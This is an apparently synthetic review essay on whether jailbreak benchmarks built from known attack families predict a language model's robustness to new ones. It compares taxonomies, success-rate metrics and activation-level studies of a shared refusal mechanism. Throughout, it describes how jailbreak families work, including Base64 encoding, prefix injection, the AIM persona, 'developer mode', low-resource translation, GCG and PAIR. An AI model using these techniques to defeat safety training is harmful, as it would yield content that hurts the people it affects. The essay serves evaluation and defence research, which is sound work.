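# Whether Testing Against Known Jailbreak Categories Predicts Robustness to New Ones

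## What jailbreaks are and what it would mean for a test to predict resistance

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, set limits on what the models may produce. For example, a model will normally refuse a plain request for instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input written to make the model produce prohibited content anyway. Its writer may present the request as part of a story, encode it, translate it into a language that safety training barely covered, or argue for it. Jailbreaks that work in the same way form an attack family, such as role-play, encoding, translation or persuasion.

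Developers and outside testers compile lists of known jailbreaks, run them against a model and report how often the attacks succeed. Readers tend to take a low success rate as a sign that the model is hard to jailbreak, even with attacks that aren't on the list yet. How far that inference holds depends on the test's predictive validity, meaning how well its score forecasts results under later or different attacks.

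No list of test prompts can include every possible jailbreak. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, estimate that there are about 10^250 possible texts just 50 tokens long (a token is a word or a fragment of one). They were writing about prompt injection, a related attack, but the estimate applies to any text an attacker can type.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker plants in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's task. The user is the victim of such an attack, whereas *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that the attacker in a jailbreak is typically the user. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote a post arguing that the two are different because people often confuse them.

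Damianakis and Psounis note that a jailbreak is defined by its target, the model's own safety training, while an injection is defined by its mechanism, in which the attacker's text overrides instructions that the model ought to trust. This works because the model does not reliably separate instructions from other text. They also count as injection any text that a user types to override an application's rules, which the field calls direct prompt injection. On these definitions the categories overlap, but neither contains the other. For example, someone who makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor has injected it without extracting anything harmful, while someone who talks a model with no application around it into producing forbidden content has jailbroken it without overriding anybody's instructions.

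The difference between jailbreaks and prompt injections limits what evidence about one can show about the other. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) notes that an agent secure against jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to direct prompt injection, because the injected task can itself be permissible. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, observe that a tester can often check directly whether an injection succeeded, for instance by looking at whether the agent sent the email the injection requested. Someone has to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded, because harmful content has no formal definition.

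### The harm and the way of asking

A harmful request has a hazard category, which is the kind of harm it seeks, such as weapons or fraud. It also has a form, which is the way it is asked, and the same form can be used to seek almost any kind of harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from an industry benchmarking consortium, treats the two as independent dimensions. The testers gave eight models 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories, first in plain form and then inside known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Because the harm stayed constant, the increase of 7.57 percentage points reflects the change in form, apart from errors in judging the responses. The testers had picked requests that had already drawn unsafe answers from at least two of twelve models, so the 11.08% rate does not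 apply to harmful requests in general.

Two other benchmarks, *JailBound* (2026) and *AgentHazard* (2026), make the same distinction between outcome and method. It matters here because a test with a thousand requests across every hazard category covers only one attack family if they all use the same role-play frame. The coverage relevant to new jailbreaks is the share of a taxonomy's attack families that a test or training set includes, which depends on how finely the taxonomy divides them. For example, the twelve attacks that Maple and colleagues implemented cover all eight categories in their taxonomy, but at most twelve of the seventeen mechanisms within them.

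### Defences and what they learn from

Most defences fall into five types. In refusal training, developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for the answers that human raters prefer. Adversarial training adds successful jailbreaks to the training data. Input and output filters are separate programs, often smaller language models, that screen the user's prompt or the model's answer. A protective system prompt, placed before the user's text, tells the model to stay within its limits. Some defences act on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers look for patterns that accompany harmful output, then block them or steer the model away from them.

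It is unclear whether any of these defences works against attacks its designers did not have in mind. In their survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that a defence designed for one attack sometimes works against others, but they doubt that a detector trained on one dataset will work on a different kind of data. Rando and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think none of the common approaches produces a system whose security can be formally analysed, which leaves testing as the only way to assess it.

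A model can refuse a jailbreak because it recognises the harmful request inside or because it recognises the packaging around it. Only the first kind of refusal should carry over to new jailbreaks, because attackers can invent packaging the model hasn't seen. Maple and colleagues warn that some developers may train models to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. In their test, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. This odd result could mean that the models were refusing the packaging, but it could also reflect real robustness, failure to understand the altered prompts, or errors in judging the responses.

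### What an attack success rate measures

The usual score is the attack success rate. Yi and colleagues give its simplest form, the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes another common form, the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. The two can differ widely. Suppose a tester tries each of 50 requests four times and succeeds exactly once on each. The attack success rate is then 25% by the first measure and 100% by the second. Making more attempts at the same requests can raise the second measure but never lower it.

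A judge, either a person or a model, decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models and compared judges. Translating requests into little-used languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, but in 4 of 150 (2.7%) under a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The attack ranked first of the eight under the first judge and last under the second. Part of the reason was that, on one of the three models, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

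*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate, just as a survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival in a wider population of patients. What the rate estimates depends on which requests the attacker has in mind, what the attacker may do, and what counts as success. Two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. The same standard applies when one rate is used to forecast another. If attacks on a defence succeed 5% of the time on a list of known jailbreaks and 40% of the time in a later study with a different judge and ten times as many attempts, the gap may have little to do with the novelty of the attacks.

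The rate also doesn't show how widely a single technique works. A universal jailbreak is one technique that succeeds across most harmful requests in a domain, and the label can matter a good deal. When a jailbreak of an Anthropic model drew a response from the US government in 2026, the company classed it as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026).

### Four meanings of "unseen"

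A static test uses attack prompts fixed before anyone tries the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the attack to the particular defence, usually by using its responses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, still classes an attack as static if a language model rewrites the prompt once without seeing the target's answer. The study leaves out adaptive methods because of the expense, but notes that static attacks tend to level off against the most robust models.

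A held-out test uses attacks, families or datasets that the developer deliberately left out of training. It may be static or adaptive. Strict separation is hard with language models because their training text may span nearly the whole internet. Rando and colleagues argue that held-out test sets no longer really exist. A researcher can keep an attack out of the data used to tune a defence, but can seldom be sure that the underlying model's training text never described it.

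Researchers who report success on "unseen" attacks may mean any of four things.

- A new prompt from a known family. The role-play scenario is new, but the defence has met role-play before. Timm and colleagues built their attacks on this principle, adapting published mechanisms to fresh wording because they expected providers to have patched the widely shared originals.
- A new dataset. Other people collected the prompts, with other requests and another style of writing. The dataset may contain families that the training data also contained, so success on it need not involve any new way of attacking.
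- A new family. Nothing in the data used to build or tune the defence works in this way. This is what "unseen family" should mean, and it is the case closest to a jailbreak that someone invents next year.
- An attack built against this defence. The family may be old. What the defence has not met is an opponent who watches its responses and searches for whatever gets through.

The four cases are not ordered by difficulty, since an attacker who adapts an old trick may do better than one who uses a new trick. The boundaries between them also depend on the taxonomy. The same prompt can be a variation under a coarse taxonomy and a new family under a fine one, and Rando and colleagues find no clear standard for what makes an attack "novel". To explain why families should matter, Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that in prompt injection, small changes of wording lead from one attack to others that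 share its strategy, but local search rarely reaches attacks with a different strategy. If jailbreaks have the same structure, a model's resistance to one family would be weak evidence of its resistance to another.

### Level, ranking and the attacker's choice

Suppose testers score several defences against the jailbreak families on a list, then attack them with families not on it. The scores could predict the level of robustness, meaning that a defence that lets through 5% of listed attacks also lets through about 5% of new ones. They could predict only the ranking, meaning that every defence does worse than its score suggested but the better ones stay better. Or they could predict neither. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know the level, while the ranking is enough for a customer choosing between two filters.

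Results from Timm and colleagues show that a test can predict the ranking of success rates on new attacks without predicting their level. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks by randomly combining 67 known building blocks, and an experienced attacker composed 500 more from the same blocks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random jailbreaks and 385 of the expert's 500 were universal. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. The random attacks therefore greatly understated the danger from the expert's. Yet ranking the ten combinations of model and domain by average success rate gave nearly the same order for both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order. The evidence is narrow because it covers only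 two models and because the expert's attacks were new prompts from known families, the mildest of the four kinds of novelty.

Even with a perfect record of past attack success rates, a tester still has to choose how to summarise them. The following invented example has ten attack families and two defences, and each figure is the share of attempts that succeed.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
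| Each of families 1 to 9 | 0% | 10% |
| Family 10 | 60% | 10% |
| Mean of all ten | 6% | 10% |
| Worst family | 60% | 10% |

When attacks are spread evenly over the families, A is the better defence. When the attacker can choose the family, A fails six times in ten and B still fails one time in ten. B becomes the better defence once attackers use family 10 in more than one sixth of their attempts, because A's failure rate, which is 60% times that fraction, then exceeds B's 10%.

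Rando and colleagues apply this distinction to the field as a whole. They accept that newer models may have become harder to break on average but argue that worst-case security has barely improved. Timm and colleagues have since found two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on which none of their 1,500 jailbreaks was universal. That is progress against a broad static test, but the worst case remains unknown because an adaptive attacker may find something the 1,500 fixed prompts missed. The highest success rate among the jailbreak families a tester has tried is only a lower bound on the worst case, and no result from a fixed list can give an upper bound.

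Suppose the list in the invented case covers nine of the ten families. If it leaves out family 10, A scores 0% on the list and 60% on the missing family. If it leaves out any other family, A scores 6.7% on the list and 0% on the missing one. B scores 10% throughout. The list therefore ranks A first whichever family is missing, and in nine of the ten cases A also does better on the missing family. Coverage of 90% would then look like a decent guide to the ranking, but A gets its best score on the list exactly when the missing family is the one that breaks it.

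That calculation assumes that the list omits a family at random. But developers often train on the same families they test. If defence A was trained on families 1 to 9, it may stop those and fail on family 10, which the list omits. The list would then always favour A, even though A would always do worse than B on family 10.

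## How jailbreak taxonomies are built and what they cover

The invented example assumed ten families of jailbreaks. Researchers have divided real ones into anywhere from two groups to several dozen, so any coverage figure depends on which scheme a tester picks.

### Sorting by cause, by language and by method of production

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt sort jailbreaks by two reasons safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, where the attacker pits the model's training to refuse against something else it has learned to do, such as following instructions or continuing a text coherently. For example, prefix injection asks the model to begin its answer with a phrase after which a refusal would not fit. The second is mismatched generalization, where the attacker puts the request in a form that the model can read but that its safety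 training did not cover. A common example is Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits.

A scheme based on causes ought to be the most useful for prediction, because one repair should stop every jailbreak that exploits the same cause. But two classes are too few for measuring coverage, since a tester can cover both with one prefix injection and one Base64 prompt.

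Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, found the existing classifications ad hoc and borrowed a structure from linguistics. They distinguish five levels at which an attacker can work:

- Orthographic techniques change the script or encoding of the text.
- Lexical techniques rely on particular words or strings.
- Morpho-syntactic techniques exploit sentence structure, for instance by giving the model an unfinished sentence to complete.
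- Semantic techniques depend on the plain meaning of the text, as in a direct instruction to ignore earlier instructions.
- Pragmatic techniques depend on context, as role-play and pleading do.

Their definition of a jailbreak is broad enough to include getting a Spanish translation app to translate into Hindi, which most people would now call direct prompt injection.

The levels are easier to apply than causes because a reader can often see them in the prompt. However, Rao and colleagues acknowledge that many attacks work on more than one level. When they sorted the attacks from *Jailbroken* into their scheme, they listed poems and style injection (asking for an answer in a set style) as both orthographic and pragmatic.

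A third approach classifies attacks mainly by how the attacker produced the prompt rather than by what the prompt looks like. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, later published as *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) sorted 17 methods into six categories based on whether and how the attacker alters the original request. Three human-based methods reuse prompts shared on a website. Four obfuscation-based methods encode, translate or break up the request. Three heuristic-based methods use random mutation or search, normally starting from a human-written jailbreak. Four feedback-based methods revise the prompt using scores or the model's internal calculations. In the two fine-tuning-based methods, the attacker trains another language model to write jailbreaks. The one parameter-based method leaves the request unchanged and alters the settings the model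 uses to generate text.

This scheme can group very different prompts together. The feedback-based category includes GCG, which adds a string of characters found by calculation, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until a judge scores it highly. The three human-based prompts, by contrast, were the ones with the most votes on the website, and all are variations on two ideas, a persona called AIM and a fictitious "developer mode". Rao and colleagues class both as pragmatic. A test could therefore cover all six categories and still include very little of what people write by hand.

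Knowing how a prompt was produced can still help a defender. Chu and colleagues found that heuristic-based attacks usually worked well against undefended models, but even lightweight defences stopped them completely. They attribute this to the human-written starting prompts, which leave similar patterns in the resulting prompts. If that is right, the defences detected the text of the starting prompts rather than anything about the search, and an attacker with unfamiliar starting prompts might do better.

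*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) gives each attack two independent labels. The first describes how the attacker searches for a working prompt, from a single attempt to repeated revision against the target. The second describes how the prompt disguises the harmful request. An attack can therefore combine a familiar search method with a new disguise, or the reverse.

### A taxonomy from a red-teaming challenge

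In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) merged earlier taxonomies, then refined the result by observing a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately attacked a model to find its weaknesses. The 48 participants, master's students at Sapienza University of Rome, each had two hours with Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Six of the nine tasks were to elicit biased, private, harmful or false content. The other three, such as extracting a hidden word from the system prompt, are closer to prompt injection.

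The challenge produced 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian, of which 185 succeeded. The researchers labelled each dialogue with every technique they found in it. Each family's success rate below is the share of dialogues containing it that succeeded.

| Family | What the attacker does | Dialogues | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Assigns a role or tells a story | 696 | 15.1% |
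| Goal conflict | Sets another goal against refusal | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in distracting or complex material | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Argues, flatters or applies pressure | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Plants false premises or bad examples in the conversation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the text | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority or a special mode | 100 | 11.0% |

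The seven counts add up to 2,296, or about 1.7 families per dialogue. This overlap makes the success rates hard to compare, since a successful dialogue that combined role-play with persuasion counts for both. Giarrusso and colleagues link goal conflict to Wei's competing objectives, and encoding and obfuscation to mismatched generalization, but they do not assign the other five families to either cause.

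They also needed two labels outside the seven families. One covered 110 dialogues in which participants used no technique, and 6.4% of these succeeded. The other covered 51 dialogues in which participants relied mainly on strings that earlier researchers had found by automated search. These had the highest success rate, 23.5%, though that rate is uncertain because it is based on only 12 successes. A test built to cover the seven families could still have missed the most successful group in the challenge.

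The researchers then tested whether the taxonomy helped a model detect jailbreaks. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful dialogues, leaving out the three tasks closest to prompt injection, and asked it to name the jailbreak technique or answer "benign". It detected 60 of the 91 (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with the taxonomy in its instructions. With the taxonomy, GPT-5 detected 13 jailbreaks it had missed without it, and missed 2 it had detected. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split that uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

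That result is limited because all 91 dialogues were attacks. A detector that simply flagged more dialogues of any kind would also have scored higher, and the experiment included no harmless conversations to measure false alarms. The researchers had also refined the taxonomy on the same challenge, so the experiment was not a held-out test of it.

A second experiment suggests that GPT-5 could tell something was wrong in most conversations without recognising the family of attack. The researchers showed it each dialogue up to the model's final reply and asked which techniques were likely to succeed. On average, it named 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. For the narrower techniques at the taxonomy's second level, the figures were 14% and 20%.

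### The MLCommons taxonomy

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sets out the taxonomy that MLCommons later used for its v1.0 benchmark. The taxonomy covers jailbreaks that consist of a single text prompt and sorts them into four families, each with two categories, based on how the attacker manipulates the prompt.

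| Family | What the attacker manipulates | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Spelling or wording, while keeping the meaning | Plain perturbations, made by hand for one prompt; transfer perturbations, made for reuse |
| Encoding abuse | The representation or format of the text | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
| Overt carriers | Open attempts to replace the model's rules | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
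| Composition and ordering | The arrangement of material within the prompt | Content framing and deception; fragment assembly |

The eight categories divide further into seventeen leaves, the narrowest groups. For example, plain perturbations split into small character changes and rewording of phrases.

Maple and colleagues assign each attack to one leaf of the taxonomy, based on its dominant mechanism, because counting a prompt twice would inflate coverage figures and make releases of a benchmark hard to compare. If no mechanism clearly dominates, they leave the attack for a future version. This is a real drawback, since the students in Rome combined families so freely.

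To find attacks, the group searched four academic databases and various online collections for material from 2015 to 2025. They accepted only English sources that gave enough detail to classify an attack, and they preferred those with measured success rates. Under a separate rule, they also included attacks that had drawn heavy press coverage or spread quickly among practitioners. The group drafted a tree of categories from existing knowledge and placed the collected attacks in it, splitting or merging branches when an attack fitted two places or none.

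Maple and colleagues stopped revising their taxonomy when a complete pass through the collection of attacks changed nothing. By then, every leaf had to contain at least one real attack, and every attack had to belong to exactly one leaf. The tree also had to stay small enough for practitioners to use. They judge that their taxonomy meets all six of their requirements for benchmarking, and that none of eight earlier prompt-focused taxonomies meets more than three. But they wrote those requirements for their own purpose, which most of the earlier researchers did not share.

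The stopping rules show that the taxonomy fits the collection, but not how many kinds of jailbreak the collection missed. The taxonomy fits partly because the group had already set aside the combinations that didn't belong in a single category.

In the v1.0 benchmark, Maple and colleagues claim to cover at least one leaf in every category, rather than every leaf. They then dropped their only content-framing attack from the results because of a problem with the automated judge. The eleven remaining attacks cover all four families (100%), seven of the eight categories (88%), and between seven and eleven of the seventeen leaves (41% to 65%), so the coverage figure depends on which level is counted.

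These percentages don't reflect the attacks that the taxonomy leaves out. The benchmark excludes attacks that span several turns, use images, or target agents (models that use tools). Excluding multi-turn attacks matters a good deal because data poisoning had the highest success rate of the seven families in Rome, and one of its main forms introduces the harmful request gradually over several turns.

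The omission of translation is stranger, because the taxonomy's requirements list it as one of the major families that a taxonomy should include. MLCommons included cross-language attacks in version 0.5 of its benchmark, but the later taxonomy puts them out of scope. A test set could therefore cover all seventeen leaves without any translated prompts.

### One attack in three taxonomies

In one of the 17 methods that Chu and colleagues collected, the attacker encodes the request in Base64, asks for an answer that begins with a set phrase, and asks for a particular style. If a developer has trained a filter only on encoded requests, it depends on the taxonomy whether this combined attack belongs to an unseen family.

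| Taxonomy | Where the composite attack belongs | Is the family new to the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Obfuscation-based | No |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Encoding and obfuscation, and also goal conflict | One is familiar and one is new |
| Maple and colleagues | Encoding abuse if the encoding dominates; otherwise nowhere | No, or the question has no answer |

The researchers made only the first placement themselves, and the other two follow from the category definitions. The filter and the attack are the same in every row. A developer who blocked the attack could report success against a partly unseen family under the second taxonomy, but only against a familiar one under the first.

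Translating a request into Zulu raises the same problem, even though it uses only one technique. Chu and colleagues put it in the same category as Base64. Giarrusso and colleagues put both in one family but treat languages with little training data as a separate technique within it. The MLCommons taxonomy has no category for it. Training on Base64 and testing on Zulu could therefore count as testing a known family, a new technique within that family, or something outside the taxonomy.

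The choice of scheme also affects how hard it is to pass a held-out test. Chu's scheme puts PAIR and GCG in the same family, although PAIR produces readable prose and GCG adds what looks like gibberish. It puts heuristic-based and human-based attacks in different families, but heuristic-based attacks often start from human-based prompts. Training on heuristic-based attacks and testing on human-based ones may therefore well be an easier test to pass than training on PAIR and testing on GCG, even though only the first test crosses a family boundary.

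### Estimating the share of unseen families

The Good-Turing method estimates how much a sample has missed. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of items whose category appears only once, divided by the total number of items. If people submit 1,000 jailbreaks to a competition and 20 of them belong to families seen only once, about 2% of the next submissions should come from families that have not yet appeared.

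The reason is that if one submission is removed at random from the 1,000, its family will be missing from the other 999 only if it is one of the 20 submissions whose family was seen once, which is a 2% chance. If the next submission comes from the same source, it is in much the same position as the removed one, so its chance of belonging to a new family is also about 2%.

If a family accounts for a share p of all submissions, the chance that it appears exactly once in N independent submissions is N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1). Summing this over all families gives the expected number of families seen exactly once. Dividing by N leaves the sum of p × (1 − p)^(N−1), which is the chance that a submission comes from a family absent from the N − 1 before it.

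The estimate depends on the taxonomy as much as coverage does. If the organisers merged most of the rare families into larger ones, leaving only two submissions in families of their own, the estimate would fall to 0.2%. If they treated every differently worded prompt as its own family, it would rise to 100%. The MLCommons procedure would lower the estimate because it discourages families with one member, which are what the estimate counts. When an attack fits no existing category, the group looks for others that use the same mechanism, and it keeps a new branch only if it helps explain how attacks differ. This is a sensible way to design a benchmark.

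In the Rome challenge, each of the seven families appeared in at least 100 dialogues. None appeared just once, so the estimate for new families is zero. The researchers had adjusted the taxonomy to fit these dialogues, and the participants lacked the time and computing resources to run their own automated search. The estimate therefore applies, at best, to more students attacking the same model under the same conditions.

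Real attackers adapt, contrary to the estimate's assumption. Suppose the developer in the competition example blocks every family that appeared in the 1,000 submissions. Attackers who notice have a reason to look for new families. Say that half of the next submissions come from people doing so, and one in five of those contains a new family, while the other half still contains new families at the old rate of 2%. Then 11% of all submissions will contain new families. These numbers are made up, but the real ones couldn't be estimated from the original sample because they depend on how hard people search and how many families are left to find.

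Copying can also distort the estimate. If one participant discovers a new trick and four friends submit it too, its family has five members and adds nothing to the estimate. After the competition, copies of a single trick posted online could make up most of the next thousand submissions.

Even if attackers keep sampling as before, the 2% is a share of submissions and doesn't measure how dangerous those submissions are. They could come from one new family or twenty, and a new family might fail every time or work on nearly every request. For a developer worried about the worst case, a rare family that works matters more than the 98% of submissions that look familiar.

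### The case for taxonomies and the case against

The main argument for a taxonomy is that it lets others check claims about coverage. MLCommons (2026) says that organisations testing with informal collections test different sets of attacks and cannot justify their claims to auditors. A better score may then reflect a change in the collection rather than an improvement in the model. Informal collections also over-represent famous tricks. The Rome results support this, since students free to choose their own methods used impersonation or fiction in 51% of their dialogues.

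A taxonomy also makes gaps in testing visible. The v1.0 benchmark reports results by category, so readers can see that it has none for content framing and deception. That gap would be almost impossible to notice in an unsorted list of a thousand prompts.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Maple and colleagues withhold the identities of individual attacks so that developers cannot train on them and attackers cannot reuse them. Authorised auditors can see the evidence, but other readers cannot find out which leaves the benchmark covers. Withholding the identities is reasonable, but it weakens the argument that taxonomies make coverage verifiable.

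The argument against taxonomies is that they record only what people have published. The v1.0 benchmark uses only attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The taxonomy includes figures for how common each mechanism is, but these count appearances in the material its makers collected, which may differ greatly from what attackers use. Someone with a working jailbreak has little reason to publish it, and the makers would have rejected a published one described in too little detail to classify.

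Developers can read the same papers and train on the families described there, which would inflate their scores, as happened with defence A in the invented example. Hiding the exact prompts makes a test harder to memorise, but the family names are public, so developers can still write their own examples of each family.

MLCommons plans to revise the taxonomy as new jailbreaks appear while keeping the existing structure stable enough to compare results over time. If it adds an eighteenth leaf, the coverage of a benchmark that tests eleven leaves will fall from 65% to 61%, even though neither the benchmark nor any model has changed. Coverage figures will also lag behind new jailbreaks, because MLCommons can add a leaf only after someone has found the jailbreak and made it known.

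## Whether different jailbreaks work through a shared mechanism

Taxonomies sort jailbreaks by what the prompts look like or how attackers produce them. Role-play and encoding belong to different families, but they could have the same effect inside the model. If every jailbreak suppresses the same internal signal that normally leads to refusal, a defence that protects this signal should also stop future families. Good results on known families would then be a reason to expect good results on new ones. If each family works differently, developers have to defend against each one separately.

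### Directions in activation space

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across the numbers.

Suppose a model represented each request with only two numbers. If harmful requests averaged (5, 1) and harmless ones averaged (1, 1), the difference, (4, 0), would give a direction for harmfulness. A new request at (4, 7) would be near the harmful end, because only the first number matters along this direction. Subtracting (3, 0) would move the request to the harmless end without changing the second number.

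In real models, researchers find directions in much the same way, by subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from the average for another. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes how Arditi and colleagues did this with harmful and harmless requests in 13 chat models. Adding the direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. Refusal therefore seems to depend heavily on a single direction, so it is a plausible common target for jailbreaks.

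### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, computed a direction for each type of jailbreak by averaging the difference between activations at the end of 282 harmful requests with and without the jailbreak. In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the directions for different types were fairly similar, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Translating requests into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak, served as a control, and its direction was much less similar to the others.

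They then subtracted each direction from the activations while the models answered prompts that had previously jailbroken them. The average share of these prompts that still worked was between 0% and 14%, depending on the model and the direction. When they subtracted a random direction of the same size, it was between 57% and 71%. Subtracting the direction computed from GCG, whose prompts end in apparent gibberish, stopped every jailbreak in the sample on all three models where they tried it, including jailbreaks written in ordinary prose.

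This is good evidence that something carries over between families, but the researchers left out Base64 and similar encodings, as well as attacks that span several turns. These are among the jailbreaks most likely to work differently. The intervention may also be too imprecise to identify a mechanism. In three of the four models, the jailbreak directions pointed partly away from harmfulness, so subtracting them pushed the model towards treating a request as harmful. Ball and colleagues found that adding the harmfulness direction made models refuse even harmless questions, so this push alone might stop a jailbreak that had worked in some other way.

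Harmfulness explained only part of the overlap. When the researchers removed the harmfulness component from the jailbreak directions and repeated the experiment on Vicuna 13B, 48% of the jailbreaks still succeeded, compared with 2% when they subtracted the full directions. On MPT 7B, the figures were 7% and 5%, so almost all of the effect there came from something else the jailbreaks shared.

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence based on the idea that different jailbreaks share a mechanism. The researchers first ran four attacks (GCG, PAIR, a genetic search called AutoDAN, and a set of human-written templates) on three models. All four moved activations away from what the researchers call the refusal feature, the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests. When they reset this feature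 to its usual level for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working.

They then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests, often removing the refusal feature during training so that the models had to learn to refuse without it. This simulates an attack inside the model without searching for actual jailbreak prompts. The table shows the share of 400 harmful requests that drew a harmful answer from Mistral-7B, averaged over three judges.

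| Attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | Refusal-feature training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% |
| PAIR | 69.7% | 43.4% | 21.8% |
| AutoDAN | 77.4% | 50.1% | 28.5% |
| Human-written templates | 72.9% | 15.3% | 6.5% |

Ordinary refusal training used the same data, so the difference between the last two columns comes from removing the feature. The improvement extends to four quite different attacks, as the shared-mechanism hypothesis predicts. But this is not quite a held-out test, because the researchers had used the same four attacks to develop the hypothesis.

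Some of the GCG prompts that still worked on the trained Llama 3 model led it to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the feature from more varied instructions, because the harmless ones they used differed greatly from these prompts in language and style. Defending the "shared" signal may therefore protect only the part that appears in the text used to find it.

He, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *JailbreakLens* that, across seven attack methods and five models, jailbreaks moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for safe ones.

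In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that accept images as well as text. They computed a direction in the model's activations from refused harmful inputs to successful jailbreaks. When an image moved the activations along this direction, their defence removed that part of the movement. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, success rates across five hazard categories fell from between 77% and 92% to between 4% and 25%, even when the direction came from a different category. This is evidence of transfer between hazard categories, not between attack families. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) likewise concerns a mechanism shared across types of harm.

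In a second test, Wei and colleagues examined transfer between attack families. They took the direction from images that illustrated or spelled out the harmful request, then tried it against attacks that rotated, mirrored, encoded, optimised or shuffled the material. On the same model, attack success rates fell from 64–85% to 9–15%. The defence transferred between methods, but only among attacks that use images. It corrects changes caused by an image, and the researchers state that it does not protect against text-only jailbreaks.

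### Evidence that families work differently

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. (They report 10,800 attempts, although 35 times 300 is 10,500.) They ran the prompts on five small models and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes used only the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything.

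On new prompts from methods in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two. Guessing would score about 50% when successes and failures are equally common. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn. On the missing method, mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. Doing worse than guessing suggests that a pattern associated with success in the known methods was associated with failure in the new one.

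The exception was Mistral, where probes did consistently better on missing methods. Kirch and colleagues note that this model had no explicit safety fine-tuning. The probes also had a much larger number of successful jailbreaks to learn from. The median method succeeded on 26% of requests and the best on more than 90%, whereas on Llama 3.2 3B the median was 2% and the best was 14%, or about 42 successes in 300 attempts. A shortage of examples may partly explain the poor transfer on the more resistant models.

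Another possible explanation is that the probes predicted success on known methods by identifying the method. On Mistral, the persona jailbreak AIM worked so often that recognising it was nearly enough to predict the result. This shortcut would not help with a new method, even if all methods shared a mechanism. Kirch and colleagues accept that there might be universal features their probes failed to find.

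*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) provides evidence from behaviour rather than activations. It compares which harmful requests a genetic search and a search driven by a language model could get past several defences. If both attacks exploited the same weakness, they should tend to succeed on the same requests. The correlation between their successes was weak, between 0.07 and 0.21.

Unequal effort explains some of this, since the genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request and the language-model search only 24. It cannot easily explain the results for one defence, the guard, which stopped 97% of the genetic search's attempts but 81% of the language-model search's. The language-model search succeeded in 55 cases where the genetic search failed, and the reverse happened in only 6. An evaluation using only the genetic search would have made the guard look much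 safer than it was.

### What each study measured

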